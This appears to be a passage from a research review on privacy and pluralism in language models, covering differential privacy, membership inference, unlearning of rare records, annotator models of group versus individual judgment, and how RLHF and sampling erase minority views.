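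Hu and colleagues also conclude that small classes remain much more exposed under differential privacy, but their result for a five-image class isn't evidence of leakage. At an epsilon of about 3, the attack identified 12.6 percent of the training images in that class and 0.13 percent in the largest. The 12.6 percent is below chance, because a random ranking of five training images and five others would put, on average, 17 percent of the training images ahead of all the others.

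The figure for a private model built on the pretrained one was 25 percent, which could also be chance with ten models tested. This model correctly classified 93 percent of new images in the five-image class. So a model can be accurate on a tiny class without clear signs of leakage, at least when the class consists of common objects that were almost certainly in the pretraining data.

### Weaker privacy guarantees for groups that are hard to predict

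DP-SGD's privacy guarantee is normally a single epsilon for everybody, calculated as if every example's gradient reached the cap at every step. *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Yu, Kamath and colleagues, 2022) calculates a separate epsilon for each example from the length of its gradients in a particular training run. Examples that the model learns easily have short gradients, so they change the model less and have a smaller epsilon. Some people therefore have much stronger protection than the advertised guarantee, which is still the minimum for everyone.

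In a CIFAR-10 model with an advertised epsilon of 7.8, the values for individual images ranged from 1.0 to 7.8, and about 35 percent of the images were at the maximum. Cats, the class with the lowest accuracy, averaged about 7.3. This was 44 percent higher than the average for automobiles, the class with the highest accuracy, which implies about 5.1 for automobiles. The privacy guarantee depends on e^ε, which is about nine times as large at 7.3 as at 5.1.

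Yu and colleagues found a similar gap when they trained a model to predict gender from the face photographs in UTKFace. The average epsilon was 35 percent higher for Asian faces, the group with the lowest accuracy, than for Indian faces, the group with the highest.

Group size doesn't explain these results well. The classes in CIFAR-10 are all the same size. In UTKFace, the Asian group was the smallest, with about 2,000 images, but the Indian group, the second smallest with about 2,800, was better protected than the larger Black and White groups. The poorly protected examples were the ones that were hard for the model to predict. Across all the datasets, the correlation between an example's epsilon and the logarithm of its final training error was above 0.9.

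In the survey, if a community's answer contradicted its neighbors', its members' gradients would stay large, so each member would use up nearly the full epsilon. These members would get the weakest privacy and the least accuracy.

The differences between classes also appear in attacks on models trained without privacy. A simple attack guesses that an image was in the training data if the model's error on it is low. It was right 79.7 percent of the time for cats and 61.4 percent for ships, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Against private models, it did little better than random guessing for any class. The differences in epsilon therefore mean that the method guarantees some classes less privacy, but this attack hasn't shown that those classes leak more in practice. Stronger attacks might still find a gap.

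A common way to help poorly served groups is to give their examples more weight in training. Yu and colleagues warn that this would widen the privacy gap, because it increases those examples' influence on the model. They suggest that developers use individual epsilons to decide which groups to collect more data from.

### Rare records are harder to remove

If a contributor asks a developer to delete her record, the surest method is to retrain the model without it, which is very expensive for a large model. Unlearning methods are meant to get the same result by modifying the existing model. Researchers usually test them by removing a random set of records and checking whether a membership attack can still detect that the model was trained on them.

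Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, repeated this test with rare records. They call a record "minority" if it has an uncommon value of some attribute, which need not correspond to a social group. In a collection of Enron emails, for example, the Houston area code 713 appears 135,307 times and the Allentown code 484 appears once. They also used rare email domains and rare judgment years in human rights cases.

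They compared three sets of records to delete: random emails, the same emails with each area code changed to 484, and real emails with the rarest area codes. The second set isolates the effect of rarity because only the area code differs from the first. The table shows some of the results for GPT-2. The score is the relative increase in the attack's success compared with a model retrained without the deleted emails, so zero is ideal.

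| Method | Random emails | Same emails, code changed to 484 | Emails with the rarest codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.190 | 0.283 | 0.340 |
| SCRUB | 0.167 | 0.251 | 0.321 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.089 | 0.140 | 0.127 |
| Langevin Unlearning | 0.093 | 0.144 | 0.157 |

Across six unlearning approaches, three attacks, three datasets and two language models, leakage was usually at least 20 percent higher for the rare records than for random ones. Llama-2, a model with seven billion parameters, showed some exceptions. Gradient ascent, which reverses training on the deleted records, went too far on this model and made those records less probable than text it had never been trained on. This also reveals that something was deleted, and the effect was larger for the random emails.

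Langevin Unlearning gave the best balance between privacy and model quality. It adds noise during the original training, as DP-SGD does, then continues noisy training on the records that remain. Gradient ascent did about as well on phone numbers but badly damaged the model in the email-domain test. Even with Langevin Unlearning, the leakage in the table is 69 percent higher for the rarest codes than for random emails.

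The emails with changed codes are a slightly odd test of individual privacy because all 100 of them in the GPT-2 experiment had the same new code. Some of what the model retained may have been that code rather than details of any one email.

A standard audit misses these differences because it averages over random records. If an auditor removes 500 of the survey's 50,000 contributors at random, there is a 95 percent chance that none of them comes from a given five-member community. If one does, her result is only one of the 500 in the average. Audits of membership inference have the same problem. In the most unequal dataset that Hu and colleagues used, the smallest class made up five of about 5,000 training images, so even identifying all five adds only 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate.

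Wei and colleagues propose testing all three kinds of deletion and reporting the worst result. This requires the auditor to know what makes a record rare. Counting area codes is easy, but finding every contributor who expressed an unusual view in her own words is much harder.

### What researchers have recovered from language models

The strong membership attack that Hayes and colleagues tested had only modest success on language models. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, found even less leakage of email addresses and phone numbers. They tested models with up to 13 billion parameters in 32 languages and argue that earlier studies mistook good guesses for memorization.

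Given the text that preceded an email address in its training data, the largest model completed the address correctly 1.08 percent of the time. In those cases, the preceding text overlapped with about 90 percent of the address on average, often because it contained the owner's name. When the overlap was below half, the success rate was close to zero. Many of the correctly completed phone numbers followed a nearly identical number, such as a fax number. Eight membership inference methods also performed close to chance.

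These results make widespread leakage of such details from pretraining look unlikely, but they don't rule out leakage for a few people. An overall score can be near chance even when a few records are exposed, and unlike the attack by Hayes and colleagues, none of the eight methods trained many comparison models. An address that is easy to guess may also have been memorized, and how the model got it right may matter little to its owner.

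Data from later stages of training may be easier to recover. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) got open models to generate examples resembling their post-training data, the smaller datasets that developers use to shape a model's behavior after pretraining. They generated a million examples from OLMo 2, a model whose training data are public, and searched its 939,000 fine-tuning examples for the closest match in meaning to each one. Many of the matches were nearly identical. They estimate that comparing only the wording undercounts such matches at least tenfold.

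Researchers recovered fine-tuning questions and answers from one model, including math problems with their solutions. They also got another model to reproduce math problems used in its reinforcement learning, some word for word. They trained a smaller model on about 930,000 examples generated this way. It performed about as well on most benchmarks as a model trained on the original data, but it was clearly worse at following instructions.

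Barbero and colleagues use "alignment data" to mean any data that developers choose to steer a model or improve a skill. Their extraction tests did not show that anyone could recover an individual rater's views. The OLMo 2 test covered only the fine-tuning questions and answers, not the 378,000 preference examples the model was also trained on, which are closer to human judgments. Some of the near matches may also come from generalization rather than memorization.

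The examples that were easiest to extract often appeared in several versions or resembled text from earlier training. Hu and colleagues found the opposite pattern for membership inference, where the rarest records were the most exposed. A lone contributor may therefore be easy to identify as a participant even if her words are hard to extract. Her words could become easier to extract if a developer copies her answer many times so that the model learns it.

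### Are speakers of smaller languages more exposed?

A language with little training data resembles a small community somewhat more than a rare area code does. In *Shared Path*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured memorization in 95 languages by giving models part of a training text and testing how well they could supply the rest. The amount of data in a language explained little about memorization by itself. Its correlation with exact recall was −0.13, and many languages with little data had lower memorization rates than languages with a lot.

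Among languages that the model represents in similar ways, those with less data tend to have higher memorization rates. When the researchers took this similarity into account, the correlation strengthened to −0.24 for exact recall and −0.56 for a measure based on the probability of the missing text. The second measure is harder to interpret, because text can be predictable without being memorized.

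Two other comparisons suggest that the answer depends on the attack. *Memorization is Language-Sensitive* (Satvaty, Visman and colleagues, 2025) found that languages with less data were consistently more vulnerable to an attack based on how well the model predicts a text. Word-for-word recall depended more on whether the model had seen the text in pretraining or fine-tuning.

Mishra, Boutet and Magnana (2025), in *The Model's Language Matters*, fine-tuned small models on medical sentences in four languages. The Italian model leaked the most text, more than 13,000 distinct passages, compared with at most about 2,700 for the French model. But membership inference worked best in English, where it was right 59 percent of the time, while in French it did no better than chance. Mishra and colleagues attribute the differences to the structure of the languages, but they used a different pretrained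 model for each one, so the models may be responsible. All four languages have tens of millions of speakers, so this is weak evidence about small communities.

### Harm that doesn't depend on memorization

Mireshghallah and Li argue that privacy researchers focus too much on memorization. They point to other risks, including models that infer traits, research tools that assemble scattered facts, AI agents that pass on private documents, and providers that leak or share conversations. A breach of one chatbot service in February 2025, for example, exposed more than 34 million messages. Of the 1,322 papers on AI and privacy they reviewed, 92 percent dealt with training data leakage or with protecting conversations from exposure, while less than 8 percent dealt with agents, inference or the assembly of facts.

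The count shows what researchers focus on, but it doesn't measure how much harm each problem causes. Mireshghallah and Li think the risk of word-for-word leakage from pretraining is overrated, especially for text that appeared fewer than four times. They consider the risk from fine-tuning real, because developers use smaller datasets and go over them more often. Survey answers or ratings collected to teach a model about different groups' values would usually be used in fine-tuning, where the risk is greater.

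Their argument is strongest for people who contributed no data. To represent a community's view, a model has to learn what distinguishes its members, and it can use the same knowledge to recognize them. It might infer from a stranger's posts that she belongs to the community, and then guess what she believes about dying. Reducing memorization wouldn't prevent this, and data from more contributors would make the model better at these inferences.

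## Do models of human judgment learn groups or individuals?

Most of the evidence so far comes from images and facts, where people largely agree on the right answer. But two people can sincerely disagree about whether a comment is offensive. Developers often settle these disagreements by training on the majority's label. Annotator models instead predict how a particular person would rate a text. An early one, in *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021), predicts each annotator's labels as a separate task, so that a majority vote does not hide the views of groups with few annotators.

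A developer can specify whose judgment an annotator model should predict by describing the person with demographic attributes, such as age and race, or by giving each person an identifier, such as "annotator 72", so that the model can learn from that person's past ratings. The model has learned something about groups if attributes improve its predictions for people who aren't in its training data, and about individuals if only identifiers help.

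### When attributes work as identifiers

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether models learn groups or individuals. They combined five datasets containing 147,297 ratings by 2,614 annotators in the US.

| Task | Texts | Annotators | Ratings | New people in the second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intimacy of tweets | 1,993 | 261 | 12,516 | 53 |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 1,500 | 262 | 13,036 | 53 |
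| Politeness of emails | 3,718 | 506 | 25,042 | 102 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 350 | 104 | 36,050 | 25 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 14,071 | 1,481 | 60,654 | 297 |

They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, an open language model, on each task with four kinds of input: the text alone, or the text with the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an identifier for the annotator, or both. They trained each version 30 times and averaged the scores.

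The first test used new texts rated by people from the training data. The model had trained on roughly 30 to 35 of each person's ratings in four of the tasks, and on about 240 in the safety task. Attributes improved its predictions in all five tasks, but identifiers improved them much more. Adding attributes to an identifier made no substantial difference.

The second test used new people, and neither their attributes nor their identifiers gave more than a negligible gain over the text alone. An unfamiliar identifier can't help, but attributes should have helped if the model had learned how groups such as older women tend to rate emails.

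To find out why attributes had helped in the first test, the researchers compared annotators whose combination of four attributes was unique with annotators who had the most common combinations. Attributes helped a lot for annotators with unique combinations but gave no consistent gain for the others. If only one annotator is a Pacific Islander man in his late forties who didn't go to college, that description identifies him as well as an ID number would.

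So learning about one person improved the model's predictions for that person, but not noticeably for others with the same attributes. Feldman's argument for memorization depends on better predictions for those other people. These results don't show that memorizing individuals helps a model represent groups, at least when age, gender, race and education define the groups.

They do show that a model can learn a person's habits of judgment and apply them to texts that person has never rated. A privacy guarantee for each separate rating would protect those habits poorly, because epsilon adds up across all of a person's ratings.

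### What the experiment leaves open

The comparison between unique and common profiles has limits as evidence. In four of the five tasks, the ten most common profiles all belonged to white annotators. These annotators made up much of the sample, so their average rating was probably close to the overall average, and their attributes would have added little even if other groups judged very differently. The common profiles in the safety task were more varied, but each covered at most six people.

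The test on new people has a similar weakness. When a new annotator has a unique profile, nobody in the training data shares it, so the model has to predict from the separate attributes. Orlikowski and colleagues also suggest that people with rare profiles may have had experiences that shape their judgment more strongly, but their data can't distinguish that explanation from identification.

The four attributes also leave out religion and politics, and rating the politeness of an email is very different from deciding how one wants to die. Some of what identifiers capture may be how a person uses a five-point scale. Someone who never picks the extremes is easy to predict, but a model learns nothing about her values from that habit. Richer descriptions, such as interviews or written profiles of someone's values, might reveal more.

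### Studies that find a group signal

Two earlier studies reported larger gains from attributes. Both used a dataset in which 17,280 people rated the toxicity of social media comments from 0 to 4. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) combined a language model with the kind of system that recommends films, which learns a set of numbers for each person and each group. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) added information about each annotator to the model's input as text. The annotators had answered a survey about their online experiences, including whether they thought toxic comments were a problem. The table shows the average error in predicting one person's rating.

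| Information about the annotator | Gordon and colleagues | Fleisig and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Identifier | not tested | 0.92 |
| Demographics | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Demographics and identifier | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Demographics and survey answers | not tested | 0.69 |

Identifiers helped one model and hurt the other on the same data, so their value depends heavily on how the model receives them. In Gordon and colleagues' model, about a third of the total improvement comes from demographics and the rest from knowledge of the individual.

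The best result from Fleisig and colleagues may also depend on recognizing individuals, since fewer than 9 percent of their full profiles fit more than one annotator. A smaller experiment gives better evidence of a shared signal. Given only annotators' race, social media use and opinion on toxic comments, their model matched the 0.79 it had reached with full demographics. On average, 31 annotators shared each combination of those answers, which is usually too many to identify one person. But adding race alone to the text gave no improvement. The most useful single question was about toxic comments, which is very close to the judgment the model had to predict.

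Jury learning shows why the difference between groups and individuals matters in practice. A developer chooses the makeup of a 12-person jury, and the system fills each seat with a simulation of a real annotator who fits the description. In one study, 16 content moderators designed juries with 31.5 times the share of non-binary people in the original data, and these juries changed about 14 percent of decisions. But the researchers had to drop some requests for combined identities because the dataset contained too few such people. If a community had only one contributor, a simulation of that person would fill every seat for the community.

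More recent work uses richer profiles or more people. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) added attributes such as political ideology and sexuality, and used two datasets with more than 2,000 annotators each. On hate speech, its best model had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms) of 0.725, compared with 0.415 for a model that used only the text. But with two other ways of encoding the text, the scores were about 0.71 and 0.70. The same people could also appear in both the training and test data, so detailed profiles may again have identified individuals.

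Cai and Zafarani (2026) avoided that problem in *When Does Demographic Information Help?* by testing on people who were not in the training data. On their main dataset of 11,143 annotators, adding demographics changed AUC by less than one percentage point for every fine-tuned model they compared. Across 1,400 random splits of the data, the gain tended to be larger when the training set had more comments and when it included other people with the test annotators' profiles. This looks like a real but weak group signal, which a study with 53 test annotators could easily miss.

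### Why averages reveal more than individuals

A weak signal about individuals can still matter for a group's average. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, explain this by splitting the expected squared error of a prediction into two parts:

expected error = error in the estimated average + σ²/n

Here n is the number of people whose ratings are averaged, and σ² measures the variation among individuals that demographics don't explain. Suppose 50 percent of a group finds a comment offensive, compared with 40 percent of everyone. A model that predicts the overall rate for one member of the group has an expected squared error of 0.26, and predicting the group's rate lowers it to 0.25. For the average of 25 members, predicting the group's rate lowers the error from 0.02 to 0.01.

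The experiments fit this pattern. Prompted models predicted individuals' ratings about equally well with and without demographics on three datasets, two of which overlap with those Orlikowski and colleagues used. But adding demographics reduced the squared error for groups' average ratings from 0.263 to 0.230. No single demographic attribute explained more than 6.2 percent of the variation among people who rated the same text.

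Some of the improvement had little to do with particular groups. Without demographics, the models predicted near-unanimous agreement that a text was inoffensive for 37 percent of texts, but the true figure was 17 percent. Mentioning demographics lowered their estimate to about 27 percent, apparently because it implied that people differ. The best version was less than 4 percentage points better than chance at predicting how a group's reaction to a particular text departed from its usual tendency.

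Averaging doesn't help much with a rare perspective, because there are few people to average. In the example, an estimate from five members would typically be off by about 22 percentage points, which is twice the difference the model needs to learn.

### Speaking for a group

Ratings reduce a view to a number, but people also ask chatbots to speak as a member of a group. In *Large language models that replace human participants*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested this with 3,200 participants and 16 identities. Members of each group answered open questions, including what it is like to have their identity in America today. Outsiders answered as they imagined a member would. The researchers also prompted four chat models from 2023, including GPT-4, to answer as members.

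They found two problems. The first, misportrayal, is that a model's answers resemble the outsiders' imitations more than the members' own words. On the question about life in America, they made 24 comparisons per identity, using six measures on each of four models. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. When GPT-4 wrote about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it dwelt on being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border.

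The second problem is flattening. On nearly every measure, a hundred answers from a model varied less than a hundred from members of the group. When the researchers placed the answers on a five-point scale, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three points.

Misportrayal did not appear when the task was to judge whether a message was toxic, because identity made little difference to the answers. Rating tasks like those in the annotator studies may therefore be weak evidence of how models handle views that depend more on identity.

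The researchers attribute misportrayal to online text rarely stating who wrote it. Text that mentions blind people, for example, often comes from sighted writers. They attribute flattening to training that rewards the most likely text. That explanation is incomplete, because a model does best in this kind of training when its probabilities match real frequencies. If 20 percent of a group's members express a view, the model should produce it 20 percent of the time. Poor learning of rare views, or the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot, may be a bigger cause.

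### Thin data or the wrong prompt?

A shortage of text about a group can't explain all of this, since the models misportrayed White people too. The prompt also matters. When Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson replaced labels such as "Black man" with names such as "Darnell Pierre", the models' answers often moved closer to what Black participants had written. The models had evidently learned something about these groups that the labels did not bring out. Making the output more random helped less, because GPT-4 became incoherent before its answers were as varied as people's.

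Training on data that links people to their opinions can help more. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) reports that training on opinion polls brought models' answers 32 to 46 percent closer to each group's real distribution of answers than the best alternatives did. Answers also improved for groups not in the training data. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) reports similar benefits for unseen countries, though models had more difficulty with new questions than with new countries.

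For groups that polls sample well, much of the failure seems to come from the prompt and from missing links between authors and their opinions, and developers can work on both. Success on unseen groups suggests that models can sometimes infer a group's answers from those of related groups. But if nothing else in the data would predict a community's view, developers can't add it through better prompts or fine-tuning until a member has expressed it.

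### Three kinds of prediction

Suppose five members of the small community answered the survey, and three would refuse a certain treatment while two would accept it. Developers might want a model to do any of three things with their answers.

To predict how one of the five would answer a new question, the model should draw on her earlier answers. Identifiers help most with this task. The model has to keep information specific to her, which she may want from a personal assistant but which isn't necessary for representing her community.

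If 60 percent of a community would refuse and nothing else distinguishes its members, the best guess for an unseen member is that she would refuse. That guess is right 60 percent of the time, and more data can't improve it. Low accuracy on new people may therefore reflect real disagreement within a group rather than a model's failure to learn about the group.

To state a view that some members of a group hold, a model needs the reasons a member might give for refusing and the different reasons another might give for accepting. It doesn't need information about who holds each view or exactly how many do. None of the rating experiments measured this ability. A better test would be to ask members whether they recognize the view and the reasoning behind it. If only one member contributed, the model would still have to learn the reasoning from her, but it could state that reasoning without being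 able to predict anything else about her.

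## Why do aligned models lose minority views?

A chatbot can learn a minority view and never express it. Developers first pretrain a model to predict text, then fine-tune it on example answers. They then ask people to compare candidate answers, train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, and train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A view can disappear at any step, and memorizing more about the contributors would help at only some of them.

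| Step | How a view can disappear | Would more memorization help? |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Nobody who holds the view contributes | No |
| Pretraining | Too few texts express the view for the model to learn it | Yes |
| Writing candidate answers | Raters never see an answer that expresses it | No |
| Fitting the reward model | Most raters prefer another answer | Only if the data show who preferred what |
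| Training on the reward | Moderate differences in reward become near-certain choices | No |
| Sampling | The software discards unlikely words | No |

Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, review how models lose rare facts during pretraining. A fact's expected effect on the model's parameters is proportional to how often it occurs, so later updates from common text can overwrite rare facts. The theorems about memorization apply to this kind of loss. But much of the evidence on chatbots concerns views that millions of people hold, and the models had plenty of chances to learn them.

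### Answers that raters never see

Raters can choose only among the answers they are shown. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how much this limits what a model can learn from them. They surveyed 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and picked one of four answers to each. Two answers leaned toward opposite values, one was balanced, and the fourth was the default answer of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model.

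Most of the requests tested one of two dimensions from research on global values. The first runs from traditional to secular values, and the second from "survival" values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression. People's preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 models available in early 2025. In English, nearly all the models leaned toward secular and self-expression values, which matched only 41 percent of people's preference scores.

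That figure probably makes the models look worse than they are, because it leaves out every choice of the default answer. People in the US picked the default 61 percent of the time and people in India 35 percent, so many people were evidently content with it.

There is stronger evidence that candidate answers lack variety. Developers usually get these answers by sampling several times from one or more models. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers from one model, the set included a traditional answer only 15 percent of the time and a survival-oriented one 30 percent of the time, averaged across models. Making the sampling more random did not reliably help. But the models could write the missing answers. When the researchers asked for four responses at once "that represent diverse values", without naming any values, those figures rose to 60 and 53 percent.

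The researchers then tested what a model could learn from each kind of candidate set. They used a GPT-4o judge to simulate a rater who always prefers the answer that more strongly expresses a given value, such as tradition. They trained Llama models on the judge's choices and measured how often the trained model's answers expressed that value more strongly than the original model's. A rate of 50 percent means no change. The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter model trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

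| Preferred value | Separate samples from one model | Samples from 21 models | Deliberately varied answers from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Secular | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

Even a rater with perfectly consistent values can teach a model little by choosing among nearly identical answers. Varied answers helped in almost every test. One exception was the small model when the researchers put examples of survival-oriented answers in its prompt instead of training it.

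The researchers used varied candidates to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Very small groups still barely appear. Only 0.3 percent of the 703 Brazilian annotators, about two people, were Indigenous. Because a model writes the candidates, they can't include a view it never learned. Raters would have to supply such a view themselves, as participants in a smaller exploratory study did when they wrote their own preferred responses.

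### How a 5 percent view becomes zero

Suppose raters do see both answers, and 95 percent prefer A while 5 percent prefer B. The standard model of such choices, known as Bradley–Terry, gives each answer a reward r and assumes that

Pr[A preferred to B] = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

The reward model fits the data when r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. A chatbot that maximizes the reward always answers A. It would do so even if the reward model had memorized every choice by the 5 percent who chose B, because each answer gets only one score.

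The reward model preserves the minority's share, since a gap of 2.9 encodes a split of 95 to 5. A chatbot that gave each answer in proportion to e^r would answer B 5 percent of the time. But the reward model loses the information about who prefers B, and maximizing the reward then discards the minority's share too.

In practice, RLHF includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the formula for the best policy under that penalty. For two answers it becomes

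odds of A after training = odds of A before training × e^(β × reward gap)

where β grows as the penalty weakens. With a reward gap of 2.9, each unit of β multiplies the odds by 19.

| β | B's share after training, if it began at 50% | B's share after training, if it began at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 0.015% |
| 5 | 1 in 2.5 million | 1 in 47 million |

In the last column, the original model matched the raters exactly, and training on their preferences moved it away from them. Smaller majorities can also become overwhelming. Zhang and colleagues used a setting equivalent to β = 20 in most of their DPO runs. If training reached the optimum at that setting, a 60–40 split among raters would move the model from even odds to more than 3,000 to 1.

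Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case "preference collapse" and attribute it to this form of penalty. They propose a different objective that makes the chatbot's answers follow the proportions in the reward model. On two older, fairly small models, it improved the match with human preferences by 29 to 41 percent on their metric. The new objective would restore B to 5 percent of answers, but a person who prefers B would still get A in 19 of 20 conversations, because the answer doesn't depend on who is asking.

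A single reward model can make that connection if the conversation includes the relevant information about the user. The reward depends on the prompt as well as the answer, so the model averages preferences only across people whose prompts look alike. If users mention their religion, and raters of that religion have judged such conversations, the reward model can learn that B is the better answer for them. For a community of 50 people, the data may contain no such conversations.

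### Separate rewards for separate groups

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proved a limit on what a single reward function can do for a group. They treat raters as a mixture of groups, where group u makes up a share η(u). Fitting one reward function to everyone's comparisons recovers the weighted average of the groups' preferences. Its parameters φ* must then differ from the parameters φᵤ* that describe the group by at least

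‖φ* − φᵤ*‖ ≥ ε(1 − η(u)) / 4D

Here D is an upper limit on the size of the numerical features that describe an answer, and ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are. With only two groups, ε is the distance between their preference distributions. A second theorem shows that this mismatch causes a loss for the group, compared with a chatbot tailored to it.

The bound mostly separates majorities from minorities and hardly distinguishes a small minority from a tiny one. The factor 1 − η(u) is 0.8 for a group that makes up 20 percent of raters and 0.999 for one that makes up 0.1 percent. For small groups, the bound therefore depends mostly on how unusual their preferences are. It also compares the chatbot with one tailored to each group, a standard that no chatbot giving everyone the same answers can meet when groups want opposite things.

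To remedy this, Chakraborty and colleagues learn a separate reward function for each group and train the chatbot to maximize the reward of whichever group is worst off. In the example with A and B, suppose each group gets a reward of 1 for its preferred answer and 0 for the other. If we ignore the penalty, the chatbot would then give each answer half the time, even though 95 percent of people prefer A. If 100 groups each wanted a different answer, the chatbot would give each group's answer 1 percent of the time.

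The worst-group method does better when one answer can satisfy several groups. In an experiment with GPT-2, 80 percent of simulated raters wanted film reviews to be positive and 20 percent wanted them to be short. Training on a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while the worst-group method produced positive and short ones.

Another experiment shows that a single reward model can serve a minority badly. When two groups were equal in size, the model predicted the second group's choices correctly 70 percent of the time. When the first group was ten times larger, accuracy for the second fell to 42 percent, which is worse than guessing. This happened because the model predicted the majority's preferences for people who often wanted the opposite.

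The remedy requires data on which group each rater belongs to. If this data is missing, the developer chooses a number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. The algorithm assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts all of that person's choices, retrains each model on its assigned raters, and repeats. With 60 simulated raters from two equal groups, it sorted everyone correctly by the fourth round.

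Training a separate reward model for each group of raters works only if the data link each rater's choices together. Suppose that on each question, members of one group choose option B 70 percent of the time and members of the other choose it 30 percent of the time. Sorting raters by a single choice would put 70 percent of them in the right group, and sorting them by eleven choices would put 92 percent in the right group. Each group also needs enough members to train a reward model. If the developer allows only two groups, a lone dissenter is placed in whichever large group is closer to her views, even if neither fits her well, and giving her a group of her own would mean training a reward model on one person's choices.

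### Where trained models narrow

Outvoting in the reward model can't be the only cause, because some models lose most of their variety before any preference training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed Olmo 3, a family of open seven-billion-parameter models, through post-training. At each stage, they generated 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a share of the original model's variety, for a version trained to reason at length ("Think") and one trained to answer directly ("Instruct").

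| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example answers | −62% | −38% |
| DPO | −4% | −23% |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | +4% | −5% |
| Variety left at the end | 38% | 34% |

The Think version learned from examples written by just two other models. Its loss of variety was especially large, at 78 percent, on PRISM, a set of conversations about values and contested topics. Versions trained directly with reinforcement learning, without fine-tuning or DPO, kept 93 percent of the original variety on average. But they trained largely on tasks such as math and code, so this result doesn't show that reinforcement learning on human preferences would also preserve variety.

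A model's answers can become less varied without expressing fewer views. On PRISM, the Think version's answers still often contradicted one another, and Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether the contradictions reflected different positions or incoherence. The Instruct version's answers became more alike in wording and position.

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compared eight base models of up to 72 billion parameters to their instruction-tuned versions. The tuned versions wrote much less varied short stories, and the larger ones were generally the least varied. This size trend is roughly the reverse of what we would expect if limited memorization caused the narrowing, because larger models can store more.

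Dierking and colleagues tested more directly whether training erases a view or only hides it. They fine-tuned three models toward one side of cultural disagreements, such as individualism versus collectivism, using everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers. The models soon chose the favored side by default on nearly all new questions. With more training, they also stopped giving the other side's answer even when told to give it. This was mostly because they could no longer tell which answer belonged to the other side, and refusals explained only a small share of the failures.

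This apparent forgetting was easy to reverse. The researchers took versions of Llama 3.1 that almost never succeeded at either task and briefly trained them to match answers to views. Success rates on both tasks rose above 90 percent on new questions, while the models' default answers mostly stayed the same. The models had probably kept much of their information about the other side. But the retraining included correct matches for both sides, in wording close to the later test, so the models may have relearned some of it. A view that a model learned from one person might be harder to recover.

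Sampling can remove a minority view that still has some probability in the model. Many systems lower the "temperature", which favors likely words, and then discard the least likely ones. Badhe and colleagues list this practice among the causes of lost rare knowledge. Suppose the choice between A and B depends on one word, and B's word has a 5 percent chance. At a temperature of 0.6, that chance falls to 0.7 percent. A common rule that keeps only the most likely words, up to a total probability of 95 percent, then removes B. A developer can change these settings without retraining, but the results on candidate answers suggest that more randomness does little once a model's range of answers has narrowed.

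### What each kind of pluralism needs from contributors

**Overton pluralism**, or showing the range of reasonable views, doesn't require a model to know who holds each one. But someone needs to check that people actually hold these views, because a model can produce many answers that nobody believes. Wu and Bodhwani found only four studies of Overton pluralism that met their criteria, and all four used a general population as the standard. None tested whether a model covers the views that members of a particular country or subgroup recognize as their own.

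**Steerable pluralism** may require personal information, depending on how users steer the model. If a user states a principle, such as giving priority to people with limited mobility when discussing car-free streets, the model must be able to reason from it but doesn't need data on who holds it. If the user instead asks for an answer "as a member of this community", the model needs training data that link descriptions of people to their answers.

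Developers who want such data have to decide whom to ask. To save money, developers often have an AI model predict each person's preferences from a profile, but these predictions are less accurate for some people than for others. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for collecting a limited number of human answers where the expected benefit is greatest. The method gives extra weight to people whose preferences the AI predictions represent poorly and to any group the developer wants to prioritize.

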